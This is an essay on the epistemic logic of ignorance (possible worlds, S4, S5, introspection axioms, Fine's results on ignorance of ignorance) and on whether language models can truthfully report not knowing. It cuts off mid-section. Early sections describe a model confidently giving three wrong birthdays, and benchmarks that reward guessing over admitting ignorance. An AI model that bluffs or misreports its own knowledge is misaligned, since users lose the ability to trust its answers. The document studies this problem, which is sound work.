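# Can an AI system reliably report what it does not know? Logics of ignorance and the evidence from language models

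## What a report of one's own ignorance is

A report of ignorance is a statement by an agent that it does not know something, usually in the form "I don't know." The question may be about a date or a chemical reaction, but the reply is about the speaker's own knowledge, and it can be true or false. Epistemic logic, the branch of logic that deals with knowledge and belief, gives such statements an exact form. They now matter in practice because many people put questions to language models and need some way to tell when a model does not have the answer.

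Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a simple case in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In May 2025 they asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond with the day and month only if it knew them. On three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, with no sign of doubt. All three dates were wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. Given the instruction, each reply also falsely implied that the model knew the date.

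### Knowledge and possible worlds

Explaining that second error requires a definition of not knowing, and the usual one starts from possible worlds. A possible world is a way things might be, specified completely enough to settle every question under discussion. An agent's information fits some of these worlds and rules out the others. The agent knows a statement p when p is true in every world that fits its information. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka worked out this account in his 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) describes as the foundational text of the field.

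The encyclopedia gives the example of Zoe, who has sharp hearing but cannot see her yard. The yard has a hen, which clucks all the time, and no dog, though a dog there would never bark. Zoe can rule out worlds without a hen, because in those she would hear silence. Two worlds fit what she hears, one with a hen and a dog and one with only a hen. She knows that there is a hen because both worlds contain one, but she does not know whether there is a dog because only one world contains a dog.

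Logicians write this down with an accessibility relation, which links each world to all the worlds that fit the agent's information there. Kp, "the agent knows that p", is true at a world when p is true at every world accessible from it. Mp, "p is possible for all the agent knows", is true when p holds in at least one accessible world. It abbreviates ¬K¬p, where ¬ means "not": the agent does not know that p is false. Ignorance whether p is then

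Ip = ¬Kp ∧ ¬K¬p = Mp ∧ M¬p,

where ∧ means "and". The two versions come to the same thing. If Zoe does not know that there is a dog, then some accessible world lacks one, which is M¬p. If she does not know that there is no dog, some accessible world has one, which is Mp. Aldini, Graziani and Tagliaferri (2023), in *A Hierarchical Characterization of Ignorance in Epistemic Logic*, trace the first version to Hintikka's book.

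The formula is symmetrical, so being ignorant of whether there is a dog is the same as being ignorant of whether there is no dog. Such ignorance leaves open which is true. A narrower notion, which goes back to a 1963 paper by the logician Frederic Fitch, is the unknown truth, p ∧ ¬Kp. Anyone who doesn't know a truth is also ignorant of whether it holds, because its negation is false and nobody can know a false statement.

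A question with more than two possible answers requires more worlds. For a birthday there are 366, one for each date. An agent knows the birthday when every world still open to it has the same date. If the agent has learned only that Kalai was born in the autumn, about ninety worlds remain. It knows that the birthday is not 1 January and is ignorant whether it is 30 September. The honest reply is "sometime in the autumn", which conveys what the agent knows and claims no more. Kalai and colleagues contrast this kind of reply with the bluff of a student who writes "September 30" in an exam.

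Taken literally, this demanding standard means that no one knows something if their information leaves open even a remote possibility of error. Whether a real speaker counts as knowing something therefore depends on which possible worlds one includes.

### What "I don't know" can cover

The formula Ip covers conditions that differ a good deal in practice. An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine describes Ramona, a demolition worker who is about to destroy an old factory and does not know that someone is still inside. If she has suspended judgement on whether the building is empty, she ought to leave it standing until she finds out. If she instead believes, falsely but through no fault of her own, that it is empty, she will go ahead, and according to the essay her ignorance may fully excuse her.

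The first condition, having no view, fits the ordinary meaning of "I don't know". Ramona believes neither that the factory is empty nor that it is occupied. Knowledge requires belief, so she knows neither.

False belief also satisfies the formula for ignorance, though less obviously, because the person who has it would never describe herself as ignorant. Let p be "the factory is empty". Suppose Ramona believes p, but p is false. She does not know p, because knowledge is factive, meaning that only truths can be known. She does not know ¬p either, because she would have to believe it, and the logic assumes that nobody believes both a statement and its negation. So she knows neither p nor ¬p, which is Ip. In terms of worlds, her information leaves open both an empty factory and an occupied one, but she has dismissed the occupied one.

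Aldini and colleagues also prove that no one can know that she herself is in this condition. To know "I believe p, and p is false", Ramona would have to know, and so believe, that p is false while still believing that it is true. A speaker who gives a confident wrong answer therefore cannot report her ignorance while the belief lasts. Someone else has to find the error, or she has to find new evidence and change her mind.

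A true belief that falls short of knowledge, such as a lucky guess, lies between these conditions and knowledge. If DeepSeek-V3 had hit on Kalai's birthday by chance, its implied claim to know the date would still have been false. Philosophers disagree about whether a person with such a belief is ignorant, but under the formula she is. The case matters for any test of a system's reports, because one correct answer does not establish that the system knew it. It also explains the familiar reply "I think it's the fifteenth, but I don't know". A speaker who knows that she believes p, and knows that she does not know it, can conclude that her belief is either false, or true but not knowledge, though she cannot tell which.

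The remaining condition is never having considered the question. From outside it looks like having no view, since the person believes neither answer. *Unawareness*, a 2014 survey by the economist Schipper, distinguishes the two as lack of conception and lack of information. He describes a firm worth $100 a share. Its owner knows that a lawsuit might take $20 off the price but does not know whether it will come, which is ignorance in the sense of the formula. A new use for the firm's product might also add $20, but this has never occurred to the owner. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) makes the same distinction between an uncertain agent, who can conceive of an event without knowing whether it happens, and an unaware agent, for whom the event is not "present to mind" at all.

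Standard possible-worlds models cannot represent this last condition. Schipper gives the argument, which he credits to a 1998 paper by Dekel and colleagues. It rests on some plausible assumptions about unawareness:

- Someone who is unaware of a thing does not know it, and does not know that he does not know it.
- Nobody knows, of a specific thing, that he is unaware of it.
- Someone who is unaware of a thing is also unaware of being unaware of it.

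Let U be the statement that the owner is unaware of the new use, and suppose that U is true. The last assumption implies that he is unaware of U, and the first then implies that he does not know that he does not know U. But the second implies that he does not know U in any world, and in a standard model an agent knows everything that holds in all worlds. He therefore does know that he does not know U, which is a contradiction, so nobody in such a model is ever unaware of anything. The computer scientists Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern avoided this problem by adding, for each world, a list of the statements the agent has in mind there. The agent explicitly knows a statement only if it is also on the list.

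The difficulty is smaller than it looks when an agent is answering a question. Asking the owner about a new use for his product brings that use to his attention, so if he then answers "I don't know", he is reporting a lack of information. But asking a question doesn't supply the concepts needed to understand it. A person who has never studied quantum mechanics may not understand a question about it, and her "I don't know" can also mean that she doesn't understand the question. The condition matters more for what an agent leaves out when nobody asks.

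### Answers, reports and language models

"There is no dog in the yard" is a first-order answer, a statement about the yard. "I don't know whether there is a dog in the yard" is a second-order report, a statement about the speaker's own knowledge, and it is true when Ip holds. A speaker can get such a report wrong by denying knowledge they have or claiming knowledge they lack. Zoe can report correctly, because she lacks knowledge about the dog in both of the worlds open to her, so by the definition of K she knows that she lacks it. Whether agents in general know when they lack knowledge depends on axioms of introspection, on which logicians disagree.

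A false report can also have more than one cause. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) separates self-knowledge, the ability to recognise what one knows and does not know, from self-expression, the ability to put one's knowledge faithfully into words. A model may fail to recognise that it lacks an answer, or it may hold the answer in some internal form and fail to output it.

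Understanding how either failure could arise requires a rough idea of what a language model does. A language model is mathematically a probability distribution over text. During pretraining, engineers fit this distribution to a very large collection of documents by adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. In post-training, they adjust the parameters further, often to reduce false statements. When a user types a question, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, picks one, appends it, and repeats until the reply is complete. The choice usually involves some chance, so one question can yield three different dates. A person who gave three different birthdays for the same acquaintance would seem to have no view about the date. Although each of DeepSeek-V3's replies had the form of a confident answer, it is more natural to read them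 in the same way than as three false beliefs.

"I don't know" is a possible continuation of the text, like any other. Its probability comes from training, just as the probability of "03-07" does, and training does not guarantee that the phrase becomes likely when the model has no good support for any date. Kalai and colleagues argue that common practice discourages admitting ignorance. Most tests developers use to compare models award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a model that always guesses when it is unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure.

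A model's reports about itself could depend on what it knows, because the computation that determines the probability of each date could also influence the probability of "I don't know". Experiments can test whether it does, and Lindsey (2026), a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, sets out what they have to establish in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He first requires a self-description to be accurate, and observes that models sometimes claim knowledge they lack or deny knowledge they have. He also requires it to be grounded, meaning that the description would have been different if the internal state had been different. A model that outputs "I am a transformer-based language model" is accurate, but it may be repeating a sentence from training without inspecting its own workings.

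Reports of ignorance can go wrong in the same way. If a developer trains a model to output "I don't know" whenever someone asks for a private person's birthday, the reply will be true for most private people. But the model would give the same reply about someone whose birthday appears hundreds of times in its training text, so the reply carries no information about what the model knows.

Lindsey also requires that the influence occur inside the model, not through its earlier output. A model fails this condition if it concludes that it does not know the birthday by rereading three conflicting dates it gave earlier in the conversation. But that conclusion may be as useful as introspection to a user who only wants to know whether to trust the date.

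A program that outputs "I don't know" to every question never gets a birthday wrong, but it is useless. A reliable system would have to output the phrase when, and only when, it is ignorant, and keep its statements about its own knowledge consistent. Logicians can state these requirements exactly and work out what follows from them, including whether any agent could meet them all. Experiments can then measure how far a given model falls short.

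## Logics of knowledge and belief, and what each assumes about self-knowledge

Zoe knows that she does not know whether there is a dog in her yard, but an agent with a different accessibility relation can be ignorant without knowing it. Logicians choose between these relations by adopting axioms about knowledge, and each axiom corresponds to a condition on the relation.

### The axioms

These logics model belief in the same way as knowledge, but with a separate accessibility relation. Bp, "the agent believes that p", is true at a world when p holds in every world that fits what the agent believes there. Axioms K, 4 and 5 have versions for belief, with B in place of the knowledge operator. In the formulas, → means "if … then", and K is the name of the first axiom as well as the symbol for the knowledge operator.

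| Axiom | Formula | Meaning | Condition on accessibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | K(p → q) → (Kp → Kq) | An agent that knows p, and knows that p implies q, also knows q. | None: it holds in every model |
| T | Kp → p | Whatever the agent knows is true. | Reflexive: every world is accessible from itself |
| D | Bp → ¬B¬p | The agent never believes both a statement and its negation. | Serial: at least one world is accessible from each world |
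| 4 | Kp → KKp | Whatever the agent knows, it knows that it knows (positive introspection). | Transitive: if u is accessible from w, and v from u, then v is accessible from w |
| 5 | ¬Kp → K¬Kp | Whatever the agent does not know, it knows that it does not know (negative introspection). | Euclidean: if u and v are both accessible from w, then v is accessible from u |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists these conditions, which are easy to check. For axiom 5, suppose the agent does not know p at a world w. Then p is false in some world v accessible from w. The Euclidean condition makes v accessible from every world accessible from w, so the agent does not know p in any of those worlds either. It therefore knows at w that it does not know p. For axiom 4, suppose the agent knows p at w. If the relation is transitive, every world reachable from w in two steps is also reachable in one,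 so p holds in all of them, and the agent knows at w that it knows p.

A logic of knowledge combines some of these axioms with a rule called necessitation: if a formula is provable, so is the statement that the agent knows it. Three combinations come up throughout the literature:

- S4 consists of K, T and 4.
- S5 consists of K, T and 5.
- KD45 consists of K, D, 4 and 5. It is a logic of belief, with D in place of T because beliefs can be false.

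S5 also contains axiom 4, although it is not on the list. A relation that is reflexive and Euclidean is also symmetric and transitive, so the worlds fall into separate groups, and within a group every world is accessible from every other. In Zoe's yard, the two worlds with a hen form one group and the two without form another.

Logicians disagree about which logic describes knowledge. Hintikka's views come closest to S4. The 1995 textbook by Fagin, Halpern and two co-authors uses S5 for knowledge and KD45 for belief. Other logicians have defended systems between S4 and S5.

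### Ignorance in S5

In S5, an agent that is ignorant whether p always knows that it is. Ignorance whether p, written Ip, is the conjunction ¬Kp ∧ ¬K¬p. By axiom 5, ¬Kp implies K¬Kp, and ¬K¬p implies K¬K¬p. By axiom K and necessitation, an agent that knows two statements also knows their conjunction, so it knows ¬Kp ∧ ¬K¬p. Ip → KIp is therefore a theorem of S5.

The agent also knows when it is not ignorant. If it knows p, then by axiom 4 it knows that it knows p, and so knows that it is not ignorant whether p. The same holds if it knows ¬p. Second-order ignorance, IIp, is therefore impossible in S5. It is possible in S4, and Kit Fine has proved theorems about what an S4 agent can know about it.

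An S5 agent would be an ideal reporter, since it could say "I don't know" in exactly the right cases. The assumption is useful to computer scientists and game theorists, who often want to model an agent that has a complete overview of its own information and draws every conclusion from it that logic allows. It is also harmless in a small model like Zoe's, where the only question is what she can hear.

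Hintikka still rejected axiom 5. He thought that someone who claims to know something commits herself to maintaining it whatever she learns later. The worlds accessible from a given state are then those in which the agent knows at least as much as she does now. A state in which Zoe has looked over the fence is accessible from her present state, but her present state is not accessible from that one, because she knows less now than she would after looking. The relation is not symmetric, so axiom 5 fails. Informally, Zoe could not go on maintaining "I don't know whether there is a dog" after looking over the fence. The same view supports axiom 4. If Zoe's knowledge of the hen survives anything she might learn, then she knows about the hen in every accessible state, and so she knows that she knows.

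This objection depends on Hintikka's demanding idea of what claiming to know something involves. A broader objection comes from the fact that people make mistakes.

### Why axiom 5 rules out mistaken belief

Ramona, the demolition worker, believes that the factory is empty when someone is inside. Three assumptions about belief look harmless in her case:

- Whatever an agent knows, it believes: Kp → Bp.
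- Beliefs are consistent, which is axiom D.
- A believer takes itself to know: Bp → BKp.

The third fits Ramona well. She is about to demolish the building, and if someone asked her whether she knew that it was empty, she would say yes. Let p be "the factory is empty", and add axiom 5:

1. Ramona believes p but does not know it: Bp and ¬Kp.
2. By axiom 5, she knows that she does not know it: K¬Kp.
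3. Whatever she knows she believes, so B¬Kp.
4. She takes herself to know what she believes, so BKp.
5. She therefore believes both Kp and its negation, which axiom D forbids.

The same contradiction arises for any agent in place of Ramona and any proposition in place of p. Given these assumptions, then, no agent can believe something without knowing it, and since only truths can be known, no agent would ever have a false belief. Kraus and Lehmann pointed out this collapse of belief into knowledge in 1986.

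The logician Wiebe van der Hoek showed in 1993 that giving up any one of the four principles avoids the collapse. But the other three still imply BKp → Kp if we drop the assumption that believers take themselves to know, which is the obvious candidate because people hold many opinions more loosely than that. The steps are the same as before. If Ramona believed that she knew p but did not know it, axiom 5 would again give her the belief that she did not know it. People could then hold false opinions, but they could never wrongly think that they knew something. Because a confident wrong answer involves that error, a logic that excludes it is no use for studying such answers.

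Halpern proposed limiting Kp → Bp to statements that are not themselves about knowledge or belief. This blocks step 3, but it results in an agent that knows it lacks knowledge and does not believe that it lacks it. Abandoning axiom D would allow Ramona to hold contradictory beliefs, though nothing in the story suggests that she does. Axiom 5 fits her least well, because she does not know that the factory is empty and does not know that she does not know it.

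### Stalnaker's combined system

Stalnaker (2016), in *On logics of knowledge and belief*, a paper that first appeared in 2006, studies the formal relations between the two notions. His own system keeps the three assumptions about belief and gives up axiom 5 for knowledge. Klein, Roy and Gratzl (2018) restate it in *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection*. Knowledge obeys S4, and two further axioms give the agent full access to its own beliefs:

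- If it believes p, it knows that it believes p: Bp → KBp.
- If it does not believe p, it knows that it does not believe p: ¬Bp → K¬Bp.

The system treats belief and knowledge differently because knowledge requires truth. A belief is a state of mind, and the system assumes that people can tell what state of mind they are in. Whether the belief is true depends on the world, so people cannot determine it by introspection.

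We can now define belief in terms of knowledge, since the agent believes p exactly when, for all it knows, it knows p (Bp ↔ MKp). Suppose first that the agent believes p. Then it believes that it knows p, so BKp. Its beliefs are consistent, so it does not believe ¬Kp. It knows only what it believes, so it does not know ¬Kp, which is what MKp means. Now suppose MKp. Then in some accessible world the agent knows p, and so believes it there. If the agent did not actually believe p, it would know that it did not, and so it would not believe p in any accessible world. Therefore it believes p.

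Negating both sides of the equivalence gives a result about reports of ignorance:

K¬Kp ↔ ¬Bp.

In this system, an agent knows that it does not know p exactly when it does not believe p. Suppose Ramona has no view on whether the factory is empty (p). She believes neither p nor ¬p, so she knows that she knows neither (KIp), and she can correctly say "I don't know". Now suppose she wrongly believes that the factory is empty. She is still ignorant of whether it is, but because she believes p, she does not know that she doesn't know it. An agent in this system can always find out by introspection that it has no answer, but it can never find out that way that its answer is wrong.

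Klein and colleagues use three worlds to show that a true belief can also fall short of knowledge in this system. The statement p is true in the first and third worlds and false in the second. All three worlds are accessible from the first, only the second and third from the second, and only the third from the third. In the third world, the agent knows p. In the first world, then, for all the agent knows, it knows p, which in this system means that it believes p. This belief is true, but it is not knowledge, because p is false in the second world, which is also accessible. An agent in the first world is right about p but cannot tell its position from that of an agent who knows p.

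Klein and colleagues prove that, in this system, belief obeys exactly KD45. Knowledge obeys S4 plus the axiom MKp → KMp, which is the consistency of belief written in terms of K and M.

"Belief" here has to mean something close to conviction, because the system assumes that an agent that believes something also believes that it knows it. Someone who says "I think it's the fifteenth, but I don't know" does not believe it in this sense. The system gives the right result for her, since she lacks conviction and knows that she does not know. Describing the opinion she does have would require a second, weaker notion of belief.

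*Logic and Topology for Knowledge, Knowability, and Belief* (2017) argues that the principles linking knowledge and belief seem plausible only because "knowledge" shifts between what the agent's current evidence establishes and what the agent could come to know from further available evidence. It proposes a logic with separate operators for knowledge and knowability, which can be used to define belief. The ambiguity directly affects the formula MKp, in which the knowledge operator is used twice and is assumed to mean the same thing both times.

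### The dispute over positive introspection

S4 and Stalnaker's system both contain axiom 4, which philosophers call the KK principle. For a long time the main objections to it were thought experiments. In one, a nervous examinee answers questions on English history correctly. He thinks he is guessing, but his answers come from lessons he has forgotten he had. If he knows the history, he does not know that he knows it. But philosophers who think knowledge requires reasons one can cite will deny that he knows the history.

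Williamson (2013), in *Very Improbable Knowing*, gives an argument that does not depend on how one judges such a story. Someone looks from a distance at a round dial with one hand and no marks. Her eyesight is imperfect, so she can know only that the hand is within a certain distance of its actual position. Williamson calls this distance the margin for error. Suppose it corresponds to five minutes and the hand points to 4:00.

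1. She knows that the hand is between 3:55 and 4:05. Call this p. It is the most she can know about the position.
2. For all she knows, the hand is at 4:03.
3. If it were at 4:03, she would know only that it was between 3:58 and 4:08. That leaves 4:07 open, so she would not know p.
4. For all she knows, then, she does not know p. She knows p without knowing that she knows it.

The accessibility relation in this example is not transitive. The position 4:03 is accessible from 4:00, and 4:07 is accessible from 4:03, but 4:07 is not accessible from 4:00.

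Williamson goes on to show that someone can know p even when her evidence makes it very improbable that she knows it. The observer knows p only if the hand is exactly at 4:00, because the range she knows shifts with the hand. If the hand can stop only at whole minutes, her evidence leaves eleven positions open, and she knows p in only one of them. The hand is in fact at 4:00, so she does know p, but the probability that she knows it, given her evidence, is 1/11. If the hand can stop at any second, the probability falls to 1/601.

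An older version of the argument reaches a contradiction by repeated inference. *The uncoordinated teachers puzzle* (Cohen 2023) presents it with a short-sighted man, Mr Magoo, looking at an unmarked clock that shows 12:17. He can see that the minute hand is not at 00. A friend who is a vision expert tells him that his margin for error is one minute, which means that if he knows the hand is not at a given minute, it is not at the next minute either. By axiom 4, Magoo knows that he knows the hand is not at 00, so he can conclude that it is not at 01. By axiom 4 again, he knows that he knows this, so he can conclude that it is not at 02. At the seventeenth step he concludes that the hand is not at 17, although it is. Williamson blames axiom 4 for the contradiction.

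Cohen attributes the problem to applying the margin for error repeatedly. The friend's information is about what Magoo knows by sight. Magoo knows by sight that the hand is not at 00, but he knows that it is not at 01 partly by inference, so he cannot apply the margin a second time. If God told Magoo that the hand was not at 16, Magoo would know it even if the hand were at 17, so the margin does not apply to knowledge from every source. *Mr. Magoo's mistake* (2008) similarly argues that the key premise is ambiguous and, when stated properly, no longer supports the case against axiom 4. A follower of Williamson may answer that all knowledge requires some margin for error. Cohen grants this for the sake of argument, but points out that each state of knowledge could have a different margin. It is hard to say what the margin would be for knowledge that mixes sight, testimony and inference.

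This reply works better for Magoo's seventeen steps than for the dial at 4:00, where using the margin once is enough to cause the problem. Suppose the observer knew that she knew p by sight, and also knew that her margin was five minutes. Since she can know p by sight only when the hand is exactly at 4:00, she could work out its exact position, which she cannot do by eyesight. A defender of axiom 4 might object that nobody knows her own margin so precisely. Williamson agrees that real observers do not, but argues informally that if the margin is as likely to be larger than its actual value as smaller, the probability that she knows the range, given her evidence, is still no more than one half.

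Other critics question whether margins for error are as widespread as Williamson thinks. Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, describes cases of inexact knowledge in which the quantity has the same value in every situation close to the actual one, and argues that the reasoning behind the margin does not work in these cases. Ramachandran (2012), in *The KK-principle, margins for error, and safety*, rejects three arguments that axiom 4 fails even in the most favourable circumstances, and finds positive grounds for thinking that it holds in them.

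Daniel Greco and Stalnaker have recently defended axiom 4 with a theory of what knowledge is. In their theory, the observer knows something about the dial when her internal state carries information about it, meaning that under normal conditions she would be in that state only if the dial were in a certain position or range. This link is a fact about normal conditions in general, so under normal conditions the same state also carries the information that she knows, and axiom 4 holds.

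In *The KK Principle and Rotational Symmetry*, Williamson replies that what counts as normal can itself change, so what is normal need not be normally normal. Soon after women first got the vote, it was normal for women to vote, but it was not yet normal for this to be normal. He also objects that the theory gives the observer too much self-knowledge. No position on the dial is special, so her internal state must either be the same for every position, in which case she learned nothing by looking, or be different for each one. If it is different for each one and always carries the information that she is in it, the theory implies that she knows a perfectly precise fact about herself.

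Nilanjan Das and Bernhard Salow offer a different defence. Someone who knows p can use that knowledge as her basis for believing that she knows p. A belief with this basis cannot be false, so it is knowledge too. Williamson objects to the idea of two beliefs having the same basis. A belief about the dial should share its basis with the belief the observer would have had if the hand had been one degree further on, but not with the one she would have had if the hand had pointed the opposite way. Sameness is transitive, so if each one-degree step preserves the basis, 180 steps do too. He concludes that only similarity of basis makes sense here. Similarity is not transitive, and the defence needs transitivity.

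Axiom 5 fails in the models that Greco and Stalnaker's theory produces. Suppose conditions are abnormal, but the observer's state is just what it would be if they were normal. She does not know that conditions are normal, because they are not. She also does not know that she lacks this knowledge, since for all she knows, conditions are normal and she knows that they are. She is in the same position as Ramona. Even philosophers who think that people always know what they know tend to accept that people can be wrong without knowing it.

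If Williamson is right about the dial, axiom 5 can also fail when nobody has made a mistake. With the hand at 4:00, the observer cannot rule out 4:03. If the hand were at 3:56, she could, because 4:03 would be seven minutes away. For all she knows the hand is at 3:56, so she does not know that she cannot rule out 4:03. She is ignorant of something and does not know that she is, although she need not have any false belief. Stalnaker's system excludes such a case, because in it an agent that does not believe something always knows that it does not know it. Accepting the dial example therefore requires giving up the assumption that agents always know what they do not believe.

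Dutant and Rosenkranz (2019), in *Inexact knowledge 2.0*, think that the usual margin models are wrong to leave little or no room for people to know what they do not know. People who have estimated a tree's height by eye, for example, can sometimes pick out exact claims about it that they know they do not know. Dutant and Rosenkranz construct models that allow for this.

Ordinary reports of ignorance can still be correct. An observer of the dial, for example, can know that she does not know the exact time. The failures occur near the limits of what she can see, where a slightly different position of the hand would have changed what she knew.

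### Logical omniscience

All the systems so far also assume that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows, which philosophers call logical omniscience. This assumption comes from axiom K and necessitation. If q follows logically from something the agent knows, then the implication is a theorem. By necessitation the agent knows every theorem, including this one, so by axiom K it also knows q. In the possible-worlds treatment, as Williamson notes, anyone who knows that 2 + 2 = 4 thereby knows Fermat's Last Theorem, since both are true in every world.

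Under this assumption, some honest reports count as false. A person who knows the rules of arithmetic has enough information to work out that 8,051 is not prime, because it equals 83 × 97. If someone asks her without warning whether it is prime, she will probably say that she doesn't know, and in the everyday sense she is right. According to the logic, she knows the answer and has misreported her own state.

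Hintikka saw the problem in 1962, when he wrote that a person may know p and "fail to see that p entails q". He first suggested calling a denial of q "indefensible" for someone who knows p. Critics replied that the problem lies in the person's limited ability to reason, not in the statement. In the 1970s he added "impossible possible worlds", which contain contradictions that the agent has not noticed. A world in which 8,051 is prime is impossible, but it may still seem possible to our arithmetician. A few philosophers, including Stalnaker, have defended logical omniscience as literally true.

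The standard repair keeps the logic and changes what K means. Kp now says that the agent knows p implicitly, meaning that its information settles p. Explicit knowledge also requires p to be on the list of statements that Fagin and Halpern give the agent:

explicit knowledge of p = Kp ∧ Ap,

where Ap means that p is on the agent's list. Implicit knowledge still extends to all logical consequences. Explicit knowledge need not, because the list can contain p, and the statement that p implies q, without containing q. For arithmetic, one has to read the list as containing the statements that the agent has worked out, since a person can have the question whether 8,051 is prime in mind and still not know the answer.

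Axiom 5 can also fail in a new way for explicit knowledge, even if the agent's implicit knowledge satisfies S5. The agent may lack explicit knowledge of p and also lack explicit knowledge that it does, because neither p nor the statement that it lacks explicit knowledge of p is on its list. Its information may imply the answer to every question about its own ignorance, but the agent may not have drawn those conclusions.

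"I don't know" can therefore be true of explicit knowledge but false of implicit knowledge, so anyone who checks such a report has to decide which kind the speaker means. The distinction would not matter for an agent with unlimited time to reason, but a real agent's report can change from true to false after a minute of reasoning, with no new information about the world.

Better reasoning does not always help, though. The arithmetician can overcome her ignorance by thinking, but the observer of the dial cannot. Williamson already assumes that the observer's logic is perfect, and she still does not know that she knows p. Ramona could also work out every consequence of what she knows and still believe that the factory was empty.

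## Being ignorant of one's own ignorance

Ramona does not know whether the factory is empty, and she does not know that she doesn't know. The philosopher Kit Fine showed that in S4 nobody can know that she is ignorant of her own ignorance. The proof is short, but it depends on axiom 4 and on the formula chosen for ignorance, and both have critics.

### Ignorance as a basic operator

So far, Ip has abbreviated a statement about knowledge. Logicians can also take the operator I as basic and leave K out of the language. The first to do something like this were studying necessity. A statement is contingent when it is neither necessarily true nor necessarily false. This has the same form as ignorance, with "necessarily" in place of "the agent knows". Montgomery and Routley published work on the logic of contingency in 1966. Sierra Miranda, Wang and Zenger (2026) point out in *Proof Theory for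 Non-Contingency Logic* that the opposite notion, non-contingency, becomes "knowing whether" when applied to knowledge, meaning that the agent knows p or knows ¬p.

Van der Hoek and Lomuscio did the same for ignorance in *A logic for ignorance* (2003). They wanted to reason about what software agents do not know. They used their logic to restate a rule from FIPA, a standard for messages between such agents, about when one agent may inform another of something. *Axiomatizing Rumsfeld Ignorance* (Fan, 2025) reports that the researchers working on contingency and those working on ignorance were long unaware of each other.

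In van der Hoek and Lomuscio's semantics, Ip is true at a world when p is true at one accessible world and false at another. This condition is the same as before, but the language is now less expressive. The loss doesn't matter for knowledge. Because knowledge is factive, an agent knows p exactly when p is true and the agent is not ignorant whether p, so p ∧ ¬Ip can replace Kp. It does matter for belief. Suppose only one world fits what an agent believes, and it is not the actual world. The agent has a settled view on every question, so every statement that begins with I is false, and we can't tell from these statements whether the agent believes p or ¬p.

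The operator also follows unfamiliar laws. Axiom K has no counterpart for knowing whether, which Sierra Miranda and colleagues prove with a model that fits Zoe's yard. Let p be "there is no hen" and q "there is a dog". Zoe knows whether p, because she knows that it is false. She also knows that p → q is true, since a conditional with a false first part is true. But she does not know whether q. Someone can also be ignorant of two statements without being ignorant of their conjunction. Bonzio, Fano and colleagues (2023), in *A Logical Modeling of Severe Ignorance*, describe two chess players, Magnus and Jan, who are about to play a single game. A spectator does not know whether Magnus will win or whether Jan will win, but he knows that they will not both win.

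Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026), in *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, set out a sound and complete system for the operator, which comes from a 2015 paper by Fan and two colleagues. Its axioms are easiest to read as laws about knowing whether:

- An agent knows whether p exactly when it knows whether ¬p.
- If it knows whether p → q and knows whether ¬p → q, then it knows whether q.
- If it knows whether p, then it knows whether p → q or it knows whether ¬p → r, for any q and r.

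Under the system's two remaining rules, an agent knows whether each theorem is true, and if two statements are provably equivalent, it knows whether one is true exactly when it knows whether the other is.

These axioms hold for every accessibility relation. Transitive relations, which correspond to axiom 4, require additional axioms. Fan (2026) notes in *Fitchean Ignorance and First-order Ignorance* that the ones van der Hoek and Lomuscio proposed are unsound, meaning that they let one derive formulas that are false in some transitive models.

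### Fine's theorems

Van der Hoek and Lomuscio quote Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defence secretary, on unknown unknowns, "the ones we don't know we don't know". Fine (2017), in *Ignorance of ignorance*, names a condition after him and compares it with second-order ignorance:

- Rumsfeld ignorance is Ip ∧ ¬KIp. The agent is ignorant whether p and does not know that it is.
- Second-order ignorance is IIp, which is short for ¬KIp ∧ ¬K¬Ip. The agent does not know whether it is ignorant whether p.

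Second-order ignorance looks like the weaker condition, because it seems to leave open that the agent does know p. In S4 the two are equivalent, and nobody can know that she is in either. The proof has five steps:

1. *Second-order ignorance implies ignorance.* Suppose the agent is not ignorant whether p. By the same argument as in S5, which needs axiom 4 but not axiom 5, it knows that it is not ignorant, so IIp is false.
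2. *Second-order ignorance implies Rumsfeld ignorance.* IIp contains ¬KIp, and step 1 supplies Ip.
3. *Rumsfeld ignorance implies second-order ignorance.* If Ip is true, then ¬Ip is false, and nobody knows a falsehood. This gives ¬K¬Ip, and Rumsfeld ignorance already contains ¬KIp.
4. *Nobody knows that she is Rumsfeld ignorant.* Suppose K(Ip ∧ ¬KIp). An agent that knows a conjunction knows both parts, so KIp. But whatever it knows is true, so ¬KIp, which is a contradiction.
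5. *Nobody knows that she is second-order ignorant.* By step 2, an agent that knew IIp would also know that it was Rumsfeld ignorant, which step 4 rules out.

Second-order ignorance implies ignorance of every higher order. If IIp is true, the agent does not know that it is true, by step 5, and does not know that it is false, because it is true. So the agent is ignorant whether IIp, which is third-order ignorance, and the same reasoning leads to the fourth order and beyond. Fine compares the condition to a black hole. He also proves a similar result for whole subjects, such as which candidates will win seats in the Senate. Nobody can know of her second-order ignorance about a subject, whether she is ignorant about all of it or only some.

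Step 4 is a special case of a theorem from Fitch's 1963 paper. The same argument works with any statement q in place of Ip, and it shows that nobody can know q ∧ ¬Kq, "q is true and I do not know it". This theorem leads to a well-known paradox. If every truth were knowable, then "q is an unknown truth" would be knowable whenever it was true. Since it is never knowable, there could be no unknown truths.

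The theorem does not apply to ordinary ignorance. If Ip is true, then whichever of p and ¬p is true, the agent does not know it. Zoe can know that one of "there is a dog" and "there is no dog" is a truth she does not know, but she cannot know which, because then she would know whether there is a dog. Fine also shows that, in S4, a statement implies second-order ignorance (IIp) if nobody can know it and it concerns only the agent's state of mind, meaning that p occurs in it only inside operators such as K and M.

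### A model with two worlds

A model with two worlds shows that second-order ignorance can occur in S4. Let p be "the factory is empty". p is false in world w, where someone is inside, and true in world u. Each world is accessible from itself, and u is also accessible from w, but w is not accessible from u. This accessibility relation is reflexive and transitive, as S4 requires.

- At u, the only accessible world is u, where p is true. Ramona knows p there, so Ip is false at u.
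- At w, both worlds are accessible, and p is true at one and false at the other. So Ip is true at w.
- From w, Ramona can therefore reach one world where Ip is true (w) and one where it is false (u). So IIp is true at w.
- IIp is false at u, because only one world is accessible from there. The same reasoning then makes IIIp true at w, and so on for every order.

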